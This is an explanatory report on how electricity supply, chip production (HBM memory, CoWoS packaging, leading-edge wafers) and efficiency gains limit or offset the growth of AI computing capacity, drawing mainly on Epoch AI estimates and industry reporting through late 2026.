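# Electricity and chip supply as limits on AI growth, and how far efficiency gains offset them

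## How AI computing depends on chips and electricity

The growth of artificial intelligence depends on specialised chips and the electricity to run them. A few companies design the chips, and one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Cloud companies and AI developers install the chips by the hundred thousand in data centres, the largest of which draw about as much power as a small city. Developers want more chips than they can buy, and they cannot use the chips they have without enough electricity. People disagree about how tightly chips and electricity limit AI and how far better technology loosens those limits, and much of the confusion comes from the units of measurement.

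Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is the main public count of these chips. Chip companies do not consistently disclose what they sell, so Epoch AI, a research organisation, bases its figures on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two, so the world totals below are accurate to perhaps one significant figure.

### From the chip to the power line

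An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that carries out huge numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, but Google makes the TPU and Amazon makes Trainium. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the processor in the same package. They hold the numbers the processor works on and feed them to it quickly. This memory is the most expensive part of the chip, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. A chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a running microwave oven.

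A typical AI server holds eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, along with ordinary processors and network cards, and draws about 10 kilowatts. Nvidia's newer Blackwell design fills a rack, a frame the size of a tall cupboard, with 72 chips that work as one machine and draw roughly 130 kilowatts. A data centre contains rows of these racks, the network switches that connect them, storage, cooling equipment, and the equipment that brings in electricity from the grid or on-site generators.

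Each of these layers adds to the power bill of a single chip. The H100 has a power rating of 700 watts. Its share of the server brings that to 1,275 watts, and its share of the networking and other computing equipment to 1,453 watts, by the figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Engineers call this last quantity IT power. Cooling and electrical losses come on top, and the usual measure of them is power usage effectiveness (PUE):

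PUE = power drawn by the whole facility ÷ power drawn by the computing equipment

A PUE of 1 would mean that every watt reached the computers. Epoch AI uses a range of 1.1 to 1.7. At those values, an H100 rated at 700 watts needs between 1,600 and 2,500 watts from the power line. A fixed grid connection of 100 megawatts supports 91 megawatts of computing equipment at a PUE of 1.1, but only 59 at 1.7.

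Power is the rate at which energy is used, measured in watts, while energy is the total used over time, measured in watt-hours. A 1,000-watt chip that runs for a day uses 24 kilowatt-hours. The electricity bill depends mostly on energy, but the size of the grid connection depends on power. A region can therefore have plenty of energy over the year and still lack the capacity to connect another large site. When AI companies speak of gigawatts, they mean power. One gigawatt is a million kilowatts, and a site that drew it continuously for a year would use 8.8 terawatt-hours.

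### What the chips are busy with

Accelerators do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training uses an enormous body of data to adjust a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Inference runs the finished model to produce output. A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens, often parts of words, and it writes its answer one token at a time.

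Inference now takes a substantial share of AI computing. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, divided its computing in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, research and development took the larger share, and most of that computing went to experiments rather than final training runs.

The distinction also bears on which part of the chip matters. To write a token, the processor has to pull the model's parameters out of memory, and in inference it often spends more time waiting for them than calculating. A faster processor with the same memory then gains little. (The details belong with the serving software, which can spread one reading of the parameters over many users.)

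### A common unit, and one conversion

Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than by counting chips, because a new chip may do eight times the work of an old one. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on numbers stored with only eight binary digits. AI works well with numbers this imprecise, and chips process them faster. The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion such operations per second. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

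To convert gigawatts into H100e one needs the power that each chip requires and its speed. OpenAI makes a convenient case, because it has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses: 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Its chips come mainly from Nvidia. Epoch AI infers from Nvidia's sales that OpenAI then had about 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for every Blackwell chip, where a Blackwell chip needs 2,090 watts of IT power and counts as 2.53 H100e. So, for each Blackwell chip and the 1.48 older chips that go with it:

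- power: 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 ≈ 4,240 watts
- capacity: 1.48 × 1 + 2.53 ≈ 4.01 H100e
- capacity per megawatt: 4.01 ÷ 0.00424 ≈ 945 H100e
- total: 1,900 megawatts × 945 ≈ 1.8 million H100e

The full model also includes OpenAI's even older A100 chips and varies each uncertain input. Its median estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

The weakest step in this estimate is the assumption that OpenAI's "1.9 gigawatts" refers to IT power, which excludes cooling. If OpenAI meant the power of whole facilities, the estimate would drop to just over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI gives that reading a 10% chance, partly because technology companies usually quote IT power. An independent estimate based on spending gives a similar result. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at the going rental price of a chip-hour implies 1.64 million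 H100e, within 6% of the power-based estimate.

The same arithmetic shows why a gigawatt of newer chips usually does more computing than a gigawatt of older ones. The table combines the power figures above with chip ratings and speeds from Epoch AI's sales data. The last column is calculated from these by division.

| Nvidia chip | Chip rating (watts) | IT power per chip (watts) | H100e per chip | H100e per gigawatt of IT power |
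|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 400 | 926 | 0.32 | 340,000 |
| H100 | 700 | 1,453 | 1.00 | 690,000 |
| B200 (in the GB200 rack) | 1,200 | 2,090 | 2.53 | 1,210,000 |
| B300 (in the GB300 rack) | 1,400 | 2,216 | 2.53 | 1,140,000 |

From the A100 to the B200, the power rating tripled while arithmetic speed rose eightfold. Smaller transistors account for part of this efficiency gain, but better chip layouts and hardware for low-precision numbers account for more. Newer chips are not always more efficient. The B300, the newer of the two Blackwell chips, has the same 8-bit speed as the B200 but draws more power, so it is slightly less efficient at 8-bit arithmetic.

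OpenAI's computing capacity has grown faster than its power capacity. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, its power capacity rose 9.5-fold, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, while its computing capacity rose about 17-fold. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports a similar pattern in the record for the largest single site, with power capacity doubling every ten months and computing capacity every seven.

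The H100e measures theoretical peak arithmetic speed, but not memory speed or how quickly chips exchange data. Two fleets with the same H100e can therefore differ a good deal in how many tokens they produce.

### How much capacity exists, and how fast it grows

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take two. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, though some chips go through a server maker first. The best-funded AI developers used less than half of the total.

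(By coincidence, the five largest designers had also shipped roughly 20 million chips by then, as Epoch AI notes elsewhere. That figure counts devices, many of them much weaker than an H100 and some much stronger.)

The capacity added in 2026 has been large by comparison. In the third quarter alone, Broadcom, which supplies Google with TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them with a combined capacity of 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is a tenth of the capacity the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has an estimated 1.5 million H100e, nearly as much as OpenAI's entire fleet had a year ago.

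Published growth rates for world capacity range from about 2.3 to 6 times a year. Some describe the installed stock, meaning all the capacity sold so far, and others describe the capacity sold each quarter. Some also cover different years.

The most quoted growth rate for AI computing capacity is 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI fitted a trend line to quarterly sales, so the rate measures growth in new sales rather than in the total stock, although Epoch AI presents it as growth in "total available computing capacity". The period includes the rush for H100s after the release of ChatGPT.

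A more recent estimate, from Epoch AI, also measures new sales. It finds that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. This rate is lower than the earlier 3.3 because it leaves out the 2023 surge, not because one estimate measures stock and the other sales. The older rate implies a doubling every seven months, and the newer one every nine. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had booked no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July quarter.

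Epoch AI estimates that installed AI computing capacity tripled during 2025. Its older estimate, which covers only Nvidia's chips, put growth at a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019, well before the boom began.

The stock of AI chips grows each year by that year's sales. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, it began the year at about 6.7 million, and sales that year were about 13.3 million. If yearly sales then grow 2.5-fold, to 33 million in 2026, the stock reaches 53 million, 2.7 times its level a year earlier. Another year at the same pace brings sales to 83 million and the stock to 136 million, a 2.6-fold increase. When sales growth slows, the stock therefore keeps growing faster than sales for a while, but its growth rate gradually approaches theirs.

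The total of about 50 million H100e for the end of 2026 is an extrapolation, but it is consistent with the latest evidence, Epoch AI's November 2026 report that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. For most purposes, it is reasonable to say that world capacity now grows somewhat more than 2.5 times a year, down from more than three times in the recent past.

Memory bandwidth, the amount of data chips can move between memory and processor each second, has grown faster than arithmetic capacity. According to Epoch AI, the combined bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 has reached 70 million terabytes per second and has been growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. This is better compared with the 3.3 for sales than with the 2.5 for recent sales, because the bandwidth figure covers the 2023 surge, though it is a running total and the 3.3 describes quarterly sales. A count in H100e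 therefore probably understates how fast the world's capacity to run models has grown. Epoch AI's *AI chips* supports this with a newer index that adds memory and communication between chips to raw arithmetic. It shows the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly, growing by a factor of 4.6 in a year in which 8-bit arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.6.

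By late 2025, the world's AI data centres had a power capacity in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI estimates that leading chips do roughly 40% more work per watt each year. Total electricity consumption still rises because companies add computing capacity faster than chips become more efficient.

Two claims about the coming years need testing. The first is that the supply of chips, or of power to run them, limits how fast AI can grow. The second is that these physical limits matter little because better chips, better models and better software for running models get so much more out of each wafer and each watt. Both could be partly true, since chips or power can be scarce even while the output of each chip rises. The effect on AI growth then depends on whether the shortage worsens faster than output per chip improves.

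## What makes a constraint binding

An input is a binding constraint if a little more of it, with every other input unchanged, would raise total output. Chips, for example, limit AI if adding more of them without adding power would raise output. An input can be expensive and slow to obtain without being binding.

### One more chip or one more megawatt

The simplest model assumes fixed proportions: each chip needs a set amount of power, and neither input can stand in for the other. Then:

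running chips = the smaller of (chips installed) and (power available ÷ power per chip)

A site with 100 megawatts for computing equipment can power about 47,800 B200 chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks, at 2,090 watts per chip.

| | Site with 60,000 chips | Site with 40,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips running | 47,800 | 40,000 |
| Left idle | 12,200 chips | 16 megawatts |
| Gain from one more chip | none | 1 chip running |
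| Gain from one more megawatt | 478 chips running | none |
| Binding constraint | power | chips |

Economists call the value of one more unit of an input its shadow price. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of a B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. At that rate, one more megawatt at the first site would bring in about $4,550 an hour, or $40 million a year, if customers rented every chip around the clock. Another chip there has a shadow price of zero, regardless of its purchase price. The second site would gain nothing from another megawatt, but another chip would earn up to $83,000 a year before running costs.

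Shadow prices hold only at the margin. Once the first site has gained 25 megawatts, all its chips are running and another megawatt adds nothing. The ratio of chips to power is also not quite fixed in practice. An operator short of power can run chips below their rated wattage or replace old chips with ones that do more work per watt. Chips and power can then both have a positive shadow price, and which one binds is a matter of degree.

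### Different kinds of shortage

Some limits cap growth, while others, such as installation time, only delay it. Installation time kept 4 to 8 million H100e out of use at the end of 2025. If the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year, each extra quarter of delay leaves 21% less capacity running on any given day, but running capacity still grows 2.6-fold a year. Growth slows only while the delay is getting longer. If the delay rose from one quarter to two over the course of a year, running capacity would roughly double that year, then go back to growing 2.6-fold a year.

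A site's power capacity is a hard limit until someone expands it. Lake Mariner, one of five sites where developers are building data centres for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, will have 378 megawatts for computing equipment, and adding chips cannot raise that. But Anthropic can also use the other four sites, which bring the total to 1.43 gigawatts, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes. The limit at one site therefore only delays the company.

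A buyer can escape some shortages by paying more. In April 2026 Anthropic was metering its customers' use on weekdays between 8am and 2pm Eastern time, according to Tech Brew's *the great compute crunch* (2026). By late May it had agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than twice what it spent on computing in 2025. Its computing and infrastructure bill reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to the company filing reported in the Chinese outlet TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). That was 58% of revenue, up from 48% a quarter earlier. The bill included $5 billion of short-term commitments, which cost much more than the same capacity would under multi-year agreements.

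In a hard shortage, by contrast, buyers cannot get more capacity in time at any price. Google came close to this in November 2025, when demand surged and it limited free access to its Gemini 3 model. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, but no company can buy and install chips within days. It could perhaps have taken chips away from its cloud customers, so this was not clearly a hard shortage.

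The Colossus deal also shows that a limit on one firm need not be a limit on world supply. Anthropic lacked running capacity, while SpaceXAI had enough to rent some to Anthropic and later to Google. The deal moved capacity to a buyer that valued it more, but added no chips to the world's total. A developer that complains of a shortage may simply have ordered too little capacity too late.

Finally, an input can be expensive without being scarce. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's TPU systems for Anthropic's use. They charged 8.5% interest on the riskiest part of the debt, which lacked a guarantee from the chip supplier Broadcom, and 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part. Anthropic got much of this money before its revenue took off in 2026. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term, though Anthropic is one company with strong suppliers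 behind it, so the conclusion may not apply to weaker borrowers. Building sites can be scarce even though empty land is easy to find, because empty land cannot replace a site that already has a large grid connection, permits and equipment.

### Signs of a binding constraint

Hardly anyone outside a company can run the one-more-unit test directly, so the most direct substitute is to look for idle inputs. If chips sit in storage waiting for power, or powered halls sit waiting for chips, that suggests the missing input is the binding constraint. But companies have little reason to disclose idle inputs, and a short wait isn't evidence of a shortage, since every chip spends some weeks between the factory and the rack. Companies also use contracts to try to avoid leaving either input idle. Anthropic's TPU racks, for example, arrive in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, and rent on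 each part of its data centres starts when the builders deliver it.

Rental prices per GPU-hour are much easier to observe. The rent on a given chip usually falls as better ones come out. One-year rentals of the H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024. The trend reversed in 2026, and by May GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% that year. Nebius, a cloud company, then raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia models by 17% to 21% from 1 October, according to Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

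The rental price of a chip depends on how it is measured. In mid-October the H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, but the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In the latest weekly figures, from late November, the B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 and the H100 and related H200 also rose, but the B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85.

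DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news bulletin, reports larger increases, citing Nvidia's November earnings call. It says customers are renewing multi-year contracts for H100-generation chips at twice the original price, and that B300 rents have risen more than 60% since launch. The doubling is hard to reconcile with the transaction index, because twice an original price of $2 would be $4, well above $2.74. It probably describes particular contracts. Nvidia also has an interest in showing that its old chips hold their value.

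Even the modest figures are good evidence of scarcity. A rise in the rent of new chips might reflect higher manufacturing costs, but the owners of H100s paid for them long ago. If H100 rents rise after two newer generations have reached the market, customers must be competing for capacity that is already running. We can't tell from these rents which input is short, because the price of a GPU-hour covers the chip, its power and its data center space together. We would need separate prices for each. If power is the binding constraint, rents for empty data centers with power should rise while unplugged chips lose value, and if chips are, the opposite should happen.

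Supplier backlogs are weaker evidence of a binding constraint than they look. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers reached $540 billion in November 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), five times its data-centre revenue for the quarter. But Nvidia made these commitments itself, so they reflect the demand it expects rather than a queue of unfilled orders. Among buyers, Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, and about half of the total before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). Companies also sign long contracts in markets without shortages, and a buyer who fears a shortage may order more than it needs.

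Output can also grow fast despite a long backlog. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter, up 110% from a year earlier. A constraint is binding if output would grow faster with more of the input, even if it is already growing fast.

"Unmet demand" is the least useful sign, because at a low enough price there is always some. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) argued in April that even record spending of nearly $700 billion a year would not buy enough computing to meet full demand, but it did not specify a price. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported more specifically that the number of tokens the world can serve grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to grow about tenfold. Token use cannot outgrow supply for long, so once all the chips are busy, prices rise, providers ration, or each chip has to produce more.

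### The chips that Microsoft could not plug in

The best-known evidence that power is a binding constraint is a remark by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, on a podcast in late 2025. Asked whether the industry might soon have too much computing capacity, Nadella said the biggest problem was power, and finishing buildings quickly enough near a power supply. Otherwise, he said, a company could have "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", as quoted in Techzine's *Satya Nadella: Power shortage, not GPU inventory, is the problem*.

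That sentence is conditional, but TechRadar's *you may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* dropped the condition and reported that Microsoft has chips sitting in inventory. This reading had some basis, because Nadella went on to say that this was his problem "today", that chip supply was not the issue, and that "I don't have warm shells to plug into". A shell is a data-centre building that has power and other infrastructure but no computers yet.

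If Nadella described his company accurately, powered buildings were Microsoft's binding constraint by the one-more-unit test, because another shell would have raised its output and another chip would not have. But he didn't say how many chips were idle, and he was answering a question about a glut, which the head of a company with huge building plans has a strong incentive to deny. The lack of warm shells may also have come as much from slow construction as from a lack of electricity. Although his remark is good evidence about Microsoft in late 2025, it is rather poor evidence about the world in late 2026.

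### The headroom argument

If developers can outbid others for capacity, the world's supply of chips does not yet limit them directly. Epoch AI built an argument on this point in May 2026. The term headroom here means the part of the world's AI computing capacity that the leading developers do not yet use. The argument runs:

1. At the end of 2025, the five best-supplied developers together used less than half of the world's running capacity.
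2. OpenAI and Anthropic are adding capacity faster than the world as a whole.
3. If that continues, their share will grow until little headroom remains.
4. From then on, they can grow only as fast as world capacity does.

To illustrate the third premise, Epoch AI supposes that the two companies start with 20% of world capacity and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share after t years is then 20% × (4/3)^t, which doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five.

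The first premise was tentative in May. In September, Epoch AI published fuller estimates of each developer's use. The table shows these divided by each of the two estimates of running capacity at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Capacity used, end of 2025 (million H100e) | Share if 16 million were running | Share if 12 million were running |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 10% | 13% |
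| Anthropic | 1.19 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 | 38% | 51% |

The premise holds if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and narrowly fails if they take two. The estimates for Google's and Meta's laboratories are the least certain, because both companies also use AI chips to rank posts and advertisements, and Google rents out many more. The 90% interval for DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.5 million.

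The second premise is less secure for 2025 than it appears. By Epoch AI's preferred estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic together went from about 0.6 to 2.9 million H100e during the year, and their share of all chips sold rose from 9% to 15%. This growth is much faster than in the illustration. But Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's capacity from spending in 2024 and from power capacity in 2025, so the change of method may explain part of the company's apparent growth. Anthropic's reported spending grew only 2.7-fold. When Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's capacity from spending in both years, it grows 3.2-fold, barely faster than the world's threefold growth. Epoch AI reasonably trusts the power figures more, since OpenAI disclosed them itself.

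The evidence for 2026 is better. Epoch AI reported in November that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, against 2.6-fold growth in world capacity. Spending and capacity grow at the same rate only if the price of computing stays the same. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, while rents rose by about 30% in early 2026. If these changes cancel out, the companies' combined share rises from 18% to 24% over the year, a gain of 31%, close to the 33% in the illustration. Anthropic's costly short-term deals suggest that the true gain is somewhat smaller.

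The two companies also have more money to bid with. Their combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). OpenAI expects to have power capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025, and its computing capacity would grow even faster.

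The illustration becomes unrealistic as the two companies approach 80% of world capacity. That would leave 20% for everyone else, and the laboratories of Google and Meta alone already used about 16% at the end of 2025. Counting all five developers together makes more sense. If their joint share grew 33% a year from 38%, it would reach 100% in the spring of 2029, or a year earlier if it started from 51%. Nobody has shown that DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are growing that fast, and slower growth would push the date back. But Google and Meta are unlikely to switch off the systems that choose their advertisements, so the five developers would run out of available capacity well before their share reached 100%.

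Other customers hold much of this headroom under long-term cloud contracts, as Epoch AI concedes, and a developer that wants it before those contracts end has to buy them out, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. AI as a whole has no such headroom, because moving a chip from one user to another doesn't increase the total. World chip supply already affects OpenAI and Anthropic through the rents they pay. It will limit their growth directly once they can no longer win chips from others, unless production speeds up by then.

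## Which parts of the chip supply chain run short

The growth of chip production depends on the supply of three components that are packaged together: a processor cut from a logic wafer, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the silicon base that connects them. A designer that lacks any one of them cannot ship finished chips. The scarcest component has changed over the past two years, and by autumn 2026 all three were in short supply.

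### From wafer to server

A logic wafer is a silicon disc 30 centimetres across. Lithography machines project circuit patterns onto it layer by layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds machines that print with it. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's leading-edge wafers, which here means those made with the 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre processes. These names are labels for generations of technology and no longer match any measurement on the chip. Epoch AI estimates that a finished wafer costs about $17,500 to $20,000 and provides dozens of usable accelerator dies, after the manufacturer discards the 15% to 50% that fail testing.

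A new fabrication plant, or fab, usually takes three to five years to go from decision to volume production. TSMC announced its second Arizona fab in December 2022 and now expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese transcript of its October 2026 earnings call. In *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave a figure of more than five years, which also includes developing the manufacturing process and designing a product for it. An additional fab for a process that already works can take less time. In October 2026 TSMC announced an extra 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, and it plans to start volume production there in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. It is also converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work, which needs no new building.

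TSMC does not sell wafers to the highest bidder, so AI companies cannot simply outbid the makers of phones, laptops and network equipment, which use the same kinds of wafer. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in July that customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold price rise, and that TSMC works with them to allocate what it has. Even so, TSMC's sales are shifting toward AI. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose 20% from the quarter before, while its smartphone revenue fell 4%.

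SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply the HBM. A typical stack holds 8 or 12 memory dies connected by vertical wires. The dies are a form of DRAM, the working memory of phones and computers, so a memory maker can switch wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. AI buyers can therefore outbid phone and laptop makers for memory wafers, as far as the stacking and testing equipment allows. Beyond that point, more HBM requires new factories. According to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), a Chinese account of SK Hynix's October earnings call, the company's managers warn that new factories add less supply than they seem to, because HBM takes more resources to make and finer circuits no longer raise output per wafer as much.

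TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, places the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Packaging takes about eight weeks, and when a package fails, the processor and memory inside it are lost too. Hardly anyone outside AI needs CoWoS, so there are few other buyers to outbid. But new packaging capacity arrives faster than new fab capacity. Equipment makers need at least seven to nine months to deliver packaging tools, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). Some designers are also turning to other packaging suppliers, including Intel. Wei says he welcomes the competition, because a chip that Intel packages can still contain a TSMC die.

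Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then build the finished packages into servers and racks. Their assembly lines need far less specialised equipment than a fab, so they can expand more quickly. Shortages of cheap parts can cause more trouble than assembly itself. Wei said in July that testing machines and power-management chips were in short supply. These chips regulate voltage inside the server and are made with older manufacturing processes. Two weeks later, Chen (2026) reported in *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* that outside packaging firms and foundries running these older processes were raising prices.

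### How much of each component AI uses

The best public evidence on the three main components comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). It covers the four largest US designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. For each component, the calculation is:

share of supply = (chips made × amount per chip ÷ yield) ÷ estimated world supply

Epoch AI starts from its own chip sales data and moves each sale back eight to ten weeks, to when the factories used the components. It then adds chips that designers had made but not yet sold. It estimates the supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer. It measures the supply of HBM in dollars, using Micron's estimates of the world market, which were $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

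TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI draws a straight line between analysts' year-end estimates. The midpoints of those estimates are 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 70,000 a month at the end of 2025. The average is 53,750 a month, or 645,000 wafers for 2025. Nvidia used about 377,000 of those wafers, or 58%.

| Component | Spending by the four designers, 2024 ($ billion) | Spending, 2025 ($ billion) | Share of world supply, 2025 |
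|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 12.1 | 31.5 | about 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | 4.0 | 8.3 | about 87% |
| Leading-edge logic | 3.1 | 7.0 | about 10% |
| Other parts | 2.8 | 5.3 | not estimated |
| Total | 22.0 | 52.1 | |

HBM accounts for $19 billion of the $30 billion rise. Designers bought more chips, and each chip carried more memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and a B300 has 288. Nvidia's move from the B200 to the B300 raised the memory needed for each H100e of new capacity by 50%, because the B300 holds more memory for the same 8-bit speed.

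Epoch AI has published three compatible figures for the designers' share of packaging in 2025, which are over 90%, about 87%, and 80% to 85%. The share was 99% in the first quarter and between 83% and 86% in the other three, which averages about 87% for the year. The 80% to 85% range covers only the later quarters. The figure of over 90% comes from an earlier analysis, which compared 2025's chips with packaging capacity over a 12-month period that began about eight weeks before the year did. Because capacity was growing quickly, it totaled 580,000 to 625,000 wafers in that period, compared with 645,000 in 2025. If the designers used about 560,000 wafers, their share of the smaller supply was 90% to 97%. The two analyses also count unsold chips differently, so the shift in dates may not explain the whole gap.

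Estimates for logic also vary, from 10% to 12%. Apple probably used more 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 than the four AI designers combined.

A 90% share leaves AI companies with almost no other buyers to outbid, but it doesn't necessarily mean the component is scarce. HBM and CoWoS have few uses outside AI, so AI designers would take most of the output even in a glut. The remaining 10% or so includes designers that Epoch AI does not track, such as Huawei, as well as idle capacity and errors in the estimates, so it isn't a measure of spare capacity.

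### How the shortage moved

In late 2024 and early 2025, packaging was the component in shortest supply. The four designers used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then nearly doubled that capacity within a year, and the share they used fell to around 84%. Industry reports from the time described stocks building up for the older version of CoWoS, although the version that Nvidia's Blackwell chips need remained in short supply.

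By contrast, the designers' share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 64% in the last quarter of 2024 to 85% in the first quarter of 2025, and to 97% by the end of that year. Quarterly figures are less reliable than annual ones, but these are consistent with the order books. SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their HBM for 2025, and by May 2026 large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and their lithography machines.

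The memory shortage then got worse. In October 2026, SK Hynix's managers said that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as the company could supply. They described its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes orders still under negotiation. Signed long-term contracts with 14 customers cover a little more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

Some customers have responded by redesigning their chips, and plan to use stacks of 8 memory dies instead of 12. Press reports name Nvidia as one of them. The dies from two tall stacks fill three short ones, so the same supply of memory goes into more accelerators. Each die in the next generation will hold more, which makes up for much of the capacity lost per stack. Shorter stacks help a designer only if it can get processors and packaging for the extra accelerators, so memory probably limited these customers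 more than processors or packaging did. SK Hynix gives the same explanation, though it has an interest in denying that shorter stacks mean weaker demand.

Packaging is short again too. Wei said in July 2026 that it was so tight that "now it limits my customers' growth", even though TSMC had expanded capacity faster than analysts expected. In its study, Epoch AI assumed that capacity would be 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts it at 130,000, with a plan for 260,000 by 2028. These figures are second-hand because TSMC doesn't publish its own. Packages are also getting bigger, so fewer fit on each wafer. TSMC now makes packages with five times the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, and is developing versions with nine and fourteen times that area.

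TSMC has reportedly considered raising CoWoS prices by 20%, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. That increase would be small for a shortage that limits customers' growth, which fits Wei's preference for allocating scarce supply among customers over raising prices.

Logic wafers were the easiest of the three to get in 2025 because AI used a small share of them. That is changing as designers move to newer processes. Most of Nvidia's chips have used the 5-nanometre family, but its new Rubin generation uses 3-nanometre wafers, which are in smaller supply and already used heavily by Apple. Based on Epoch AI's figures, the four designers used about 380,000 leading-edge wafers in 2025, and about 1.4 million 3-nanometre wafers were made worldwide. If all the designers' wafers had been 3-nanometre ones, they would have needed 27% of that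 supply instead of 10% of the combined leading-edge supply. Their demand has grown since then.

*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026), citing supply-chain sources, reports that 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre wafers were in short supply by September 2026, along with CoWoS packaging. Nvidia and Apple still had the largest allocations, and Amazon had won more 3-nanometre capacity for its own chips. AI needs these wafers for ordinary processors (CPUs) as well as accelerators. AI agents run much of their work on CPUs, and TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones with the same processes.

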